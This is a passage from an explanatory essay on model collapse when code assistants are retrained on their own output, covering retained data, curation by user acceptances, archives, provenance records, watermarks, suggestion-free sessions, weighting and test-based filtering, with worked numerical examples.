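Keeping all past data makes recovery much slower. Each round removes a fraction of the gap equal to the new human data's share of the whole pool, and that share falls as the pool grows. If every round adds the same amounts, the gap shrinks roughly as t^(−f), where t is the number of rounds and f is the fraction of each round's additions that is new human data. If f is one fifth, the total number of rounds must increase 32-fold to halve the gap. After ten rounds, about 66% of the gap remains if the starting pool is as large as one round's additions, and about 87% remains if it is ten times as large.

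Accumulating data helps in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments but slows recovery in Hardt's model because the two start from different data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with good data, and keeping it protects later models from the noise that each round adds. Hardt starts with a pool that already differs from human writing, and keeping everything preserves that difference. Both effects apply to a developer whose pool is mostly old human code. The old code protects against noise but also keeps the model choosing the libraries people used in the past.

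### Rare cases and finite samples

Hardt's equations describe a population model, which learns the exact proportions in unlimited data. Such a model never changes when trained only on its own output, because it reproduces the distribution it started with. Rare cases disappear in the work of Shumailov and colleagues because real training sets are finite.

Suppose one file in a million uses a certain library, and each round trains on a million files, 200,000 of them fresh human ones. In the population model, the library's share stays at one in a million forever, but a real sample could easily contain no files that use it. After that, the library could return only through the fresh human files, which have about an 18% chance of including it in each round, so it would take five or six rounds on average to return.

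Fresh data reduce the effect of systematic errors but don't remove them. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that receive a fixed share of fresh samples in every round. Truncation error, which comes from an approximation in how these models work, was enough on its own to push them progressively further from the real data. Under Taori and Hashimoto's limit on drift, a small error in each round can grow to at most five times its size if a model produces 80% of each round's data.

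Dohmatob and colleagues' recursion links the two theories. It multiplies the squared error by p² each round, as Hardt's multiplies the gap by λ, but it also adds a term for finite-sample noise. This term disappears with unlimited data, leaving Hardt's equation.

### When people choose what survives

Most of these experiments train on whatever the model writes, but an assistant's users keep some suggestions and dismiss others. Ferbach and colleagues, whose work Dohmatob and colleagues discuss, studied this kind of choice and gave their result as the title, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024).

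An acceptance is such a choice, because the user decides whether a piece of model output survives into the next dataset. Suppose a model suggests pandas and Polars equally often, users accept them at the earlier example's rates of 28% and 22%, and the next model learns to reproduce the accepted suggestions. Each round multiplies the odds of pandas by the ratio of the acceptance rates:

odds(next) = odds(now) × 28/22

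After ten rounds, the odds are about 11 to 1, and pandas makes up 92% of the suggestions. Users' preferences have not changed. The model has optimized for them in the sense that users now accept its suggestions at close to the highest possible rate.

Human-origin data limit this effect. If half of each training set came from programmers who worked unaided and chose each library equally often, the share of pandas would settle at about 56%. Selection accounts for the six points above an even split.

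Biased selection can also speed up collapse, according to 2026 work cited in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). But selection can help if it rests on something other than taste. Guo and colleagues found that their quality filter preserved the structure of their models' language much better than random filtering did. They also cite a result by Gillman and colleagues that corrections based on expert knowledge make retraining loops far more stable. A user who accepts an assistant's suggestion may be exercising expert judgement or only avoiding the effort of typing something else, so acceptances fall somewhere between biased selection and expert correction.

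### Archives from before assistants

The simplest human-origin data to use were collected before language models became common. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that developers who crawled the web before then have a "first mover advantage". Keeping such data has the strongest evidence of any remedy, since retaining a tenth of the Wikipedia articles and accumulating the stories both slowed or prevented decline.

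Training on an archive, however, keeps a model out of date. In Hardt's recursion, the model converges to whatever source supplies the fixed share of its training data. If that source were code from 2019 and the rest came from the model, the share of code using Polars would approach zero, because Polars did not exist in 2019. Archived code also calls functions that libraries have since deprecated. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from the one that matters for the test, so an outdated human archive counts as synthetic. It has its own c², and giving it a fixed share of the training data would put a floor on the error.

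Developers can deal with much of this without discarding the archive. They could run old programs against current versions of their libraries, count deprecation warnings as failures, and update or label the calls that fail. Labelling is sometimes better than updating, since many projects deliberately use old versions. Old projects can be hard to run, though, and these checks would not add Polars to code that predates it. An archive is therefore more useful for preserving variety in naming, structure and problem-solving than for teaching a model which library to import.

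### Recorded provenance and watermarks

A company could separate human text from model text in new work by keeping its editor's record of who wrote each character. The published file doesn't include this record, and the record doesn't cover text pasted from a competitor's chatbot. Keeping it also means storing a detailed account of how each person works. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies that build and deploy language models share provenance information, since it is unclear how else anyone could track model output at scale. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies include evidence that code models degrade when trained on their own output, but give developers no way to judge an unlabelled corpus.

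Even with perfect records of what the assistant wrote, the text left after removing it would not be representative. Suppose 1,000 new files load a table, 600 with pandas and 400 with Polars, and the assistant supplied 70% of the pandas imports and 10% of the Polars ones. Removing the assistant's imports leaves 180 for pandas and 360 for Polars. This raises Polars' share from 40% to 67%, because many people who typed an import by hand did so to override the assistant's suggestion.

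Watermarks could identify model text after publication. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split in two at every step, and the model favours one half. In unmarked text, about 50% of tokens come from the favoured half. If the share in marked text is 75%, a 200-token passage will have about 150 favoured tokens, which unmarked text would almost never reach by chance. A 12-token suggestion would have about nine, but roughly 7% of unmarked snippets of that length would have at least nine too. Short suggestions are therefore hard to identify individually. Code also leaves less room for a watermark than prose does. For example, nearly everyone writes `pd` after `import pandas as`.

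A later model trained on watermarked text can inherit the pattern faintly. If 5% of its training text were marked and it reproduced the mixture exactly, about 51.3% of its own tokens would fall in the favoured half. This difference is too small to notice in 1,000 tokens but easy to detect in 100,000. The owner of the watermark key could use it to check whether another model had learned from the owner's marked text, without seeing the training data. The real trace would probably be weaker, since a model would have to learn the pattern separately for many combinations of words. Detection would also come too late to keep marked text out of that model, though it could warn developers about the next one. The method also depends on cooperation, because anyone running an open-weight model can turn off its watermark.

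### Sessions without suggestions

Companies could also collect new human writing by switching suggestions off in a small share of sessions. This would produce current code, including new libraries and functions, from people working on real tasks. However, users would lose the tool for a while, and some would paste in code from another assistant.

How much such data a company would need depends on how often it retrains. If suggestion-free sessions supplied 2% of each round's data and the latest model supplied the rest, the gap would halve in about 34 rounds by Hardt's formula. That would take about five weeks for a company that retrained every day, but more than eleven years for one that released three models a year. The label route could therefore stay close to human preferences with a small sample, much smaller than the corpus route would need.

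People may have picked up the model's style and keep using it when the assistant is off. Their unaided writing would then pull the model back less strongly, but would still have some effect unless they had adopted the model's habits completely. If a quarter of what people write unaided follows the model and the rest follows their own preferences, a synthetic share of 80% behaves like 85%, and the gap after ten rounds is 20% of the original instead of 11%. The writing experiments were too short to show how much of the model's style people absorb. Comparing suggestion-free sessions with archives would show how far unaided writing had moved, although some of the movement would have happened without assistants.

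### Weighting, tests and compilers

A developer who knows which examples are human can give them more weight. Dohmatob and colleagues tested this on their regression problem and found that, with plenty of real data, the best weight for the flawed examples approaches zero. Any fixed weight above zero leaves some error that more data cannot remove. Weighting also cannot fill gaps in scarce human data. Counting each suggestion-free session ten times would increase its influence on common choices, but it would not add a library that none of those programmers used.

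Imperfect filtering still helps in their formula, because the floor depends on the square of the flawed share. Suppose 300 of 1,000 files are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of the AI files but wrongly flags 10% of the human ones. Removing the flagged files leaves 30 AI files and 630 human ones, so the AI share falls from 30% to 4.5% and the floor drops by a factor of about 44. The 70 human files lost are probably the most predictable ones. The estimate of the floor assumes that the AI files the detector misses are no worse than the ones it catches.

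Tests and compilers check code regardless of who wrote it. Whether a program compiles does not depend on the model's predictions, so the result is a stable signal in Hardt's sense. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites a proof that sufficiently effective verification of synthetic data can mitigate collapse. Guo and colleagues' filter is a related case. They repeated its test with a judge from a different model family to check that the benefit did not come from a judge favouring its own. But running tests on code takes computing time, many published files have no tests, and a model that writes both the program and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Tests also provide no basis for choosing between pandas and Polars when both give the right answer.

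Human-written data can be flawed, as with the insecure code and old function calls that the first models learned from. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment used the TinyStories collection, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as its "real" data, and keeping it still protected later models. In these experiments, the original data gave later models a source they could not alter. For an assistant, people's unaided work serves as that source, and it also contains information about what people would choose, which no model-written collection can supply.

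Developers can therefore apply the same tests to human and model-written code. To keep the tests from changing the share of model-written code, they could filter each source separately and then combine the two in a fixed ratio. This filtering requires provenance records that show which source each file came from.
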